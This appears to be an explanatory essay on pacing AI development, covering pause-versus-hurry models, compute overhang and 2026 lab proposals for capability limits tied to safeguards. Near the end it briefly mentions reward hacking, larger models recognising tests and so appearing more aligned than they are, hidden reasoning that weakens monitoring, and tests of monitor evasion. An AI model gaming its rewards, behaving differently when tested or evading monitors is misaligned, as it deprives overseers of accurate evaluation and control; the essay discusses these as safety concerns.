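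One model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that the risk of extinction rises with consumption. When extra consumption loses its value quickly, a planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. The forum post *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* extends his model and, after correcting a coding error, finds that some pause is best under some assumptions.

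### Is it better to start early?

A slow take-off gives more companies and countries time to build dangerous AI. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. Developers who make their systems less capable for the sake of safety would also have to compete with those who don't. A sudden take-off could put a careful developer far enough ahead to stop the rest, but the leader could also be careless.

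In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was to reach human-level AI soon and then have a slow take-off. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument, though its authors don't fully accept it. They give two reasons why an early start might lead to a slower take-off. There were only a handful of leading companies, all Western and most openly concerned about safety, so they might find it easier to agree to slow down. An early start would also leave a smaller "overhang", a stock of unused resources that developers could suddenly apply to AI. If governments banned large training runs for five years while the supply of chips doubled every two years, developers could train on almost six times as many chips as soon as the ban ended.

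The argument also depends on time during the take-off being worth more than time before it. That is plausible, because researchers could study powerful systems directly and governments usually make rules only after they see a problem. One commenter guessed that time during the take-off is ten times as valuable for safety research. Another guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten the take-off by three months. If both are right, the pause would gain six months of present research but lose the equivalent of 30. With the same three-month loss, the pause would help only if time during the take-off were worth less than twice as much as time now.

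A commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow take-off, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter still favoured hurrying, based on two imagined worlds that were assumed to be equally likely. In the first, a fast take-off is unavoidable and AI is hard to control, so people have a 1% chance of survival if companies hold back and none if they hurry. In the second, the overhang matters a great deal, and the chance of survival is 5% if companies hold back and 50% if they hurry. The average chance is therefore 25% with hurrying and 3% with holding back, but almost all of that difference comes from the 50% figure, which the commenter made up. The argument that agreement would be easy has also weakened since 2023, because Chinese developers now release strong models that anyone can download.

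*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that hurrying towards take-off can make the take-off itself faster. In this model, take-off begins when spending, chips and software together bring AI to a fixed level. Companies that reach that level by spending more leave more software improvements undiscovered, and AIs doing research can then find them quickly. Larger training runs also leave more chips for running those AIs. When companies used up their room for extra spending three times as fast before take-off, the top speed of take-off rose from a tenfold gain every 15 days to one every seven days.

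Pausing software research has a similar effect in the model, because it also leaves easy improvements for later. Many of the model's numbers are arbitrary, so only the direction of the effect means much. One reader replied that the supply of chips keeps growing, so spending less now leaves a larger overhang.

What people slow down therefore matters as much as how long they slow it for. A limit on chip production would prevent a stock of chips from building up. It might also be easier to enforce than a limit on software, because chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

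### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. That month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

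A six-week delay would lengthen a year-long take-off by only about 12%, so its value depends on what researchers accomplish in those weeks. A delay can also hurt the company that pauses. OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that a cautious company does not fall behind, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

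On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that people might lose control of even an AI with the right goals if they could not understand it. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models.

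In 2023, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever suggested a limit on how much AI's abilities could grow in a year. That would give people the same amount of time for each step, regardless of how well safety research was going. The new proposal ties each step to safeguards, so developers don't have to wait once the safeguards are ready. But somebody has to judge whether they are ready. In Pachocki's version, each company would adopt the common limits and commit to not crossing them too soon.

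OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, so a limit at that level would not have covered them.

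Kaplan, who supports shared measures for pacing AI, thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that companies' figures are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text.

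Kaplan warns that a limit might also lead companies to manipulate the measure, or to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger pretrained models have shown less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones. That might be a reason not to limit pretraining, but larger models are also better at recognising tests, so they may be less aligned than their scores suggest. Kaplan accepts part of OpenAI's concern, because models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

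Much of AI's progress would continue even under a strictly enforced limit on perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among such models, with a range of 35 to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would slow the index's growth from 14 points a year to about seven, close to its pace before April 2024. Progress might slow less, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't limit.

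Amodei argues that careful choices by developers and governments can make AI's risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race. A developer can make each of its steps safer and still raise the total risk if it pushes its rivals to move sooner and with less preparation.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor. The wait would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. If each wait lasted a month, five fourfold improvements, which together make a gain of about a thousandfold, would take at least five months.
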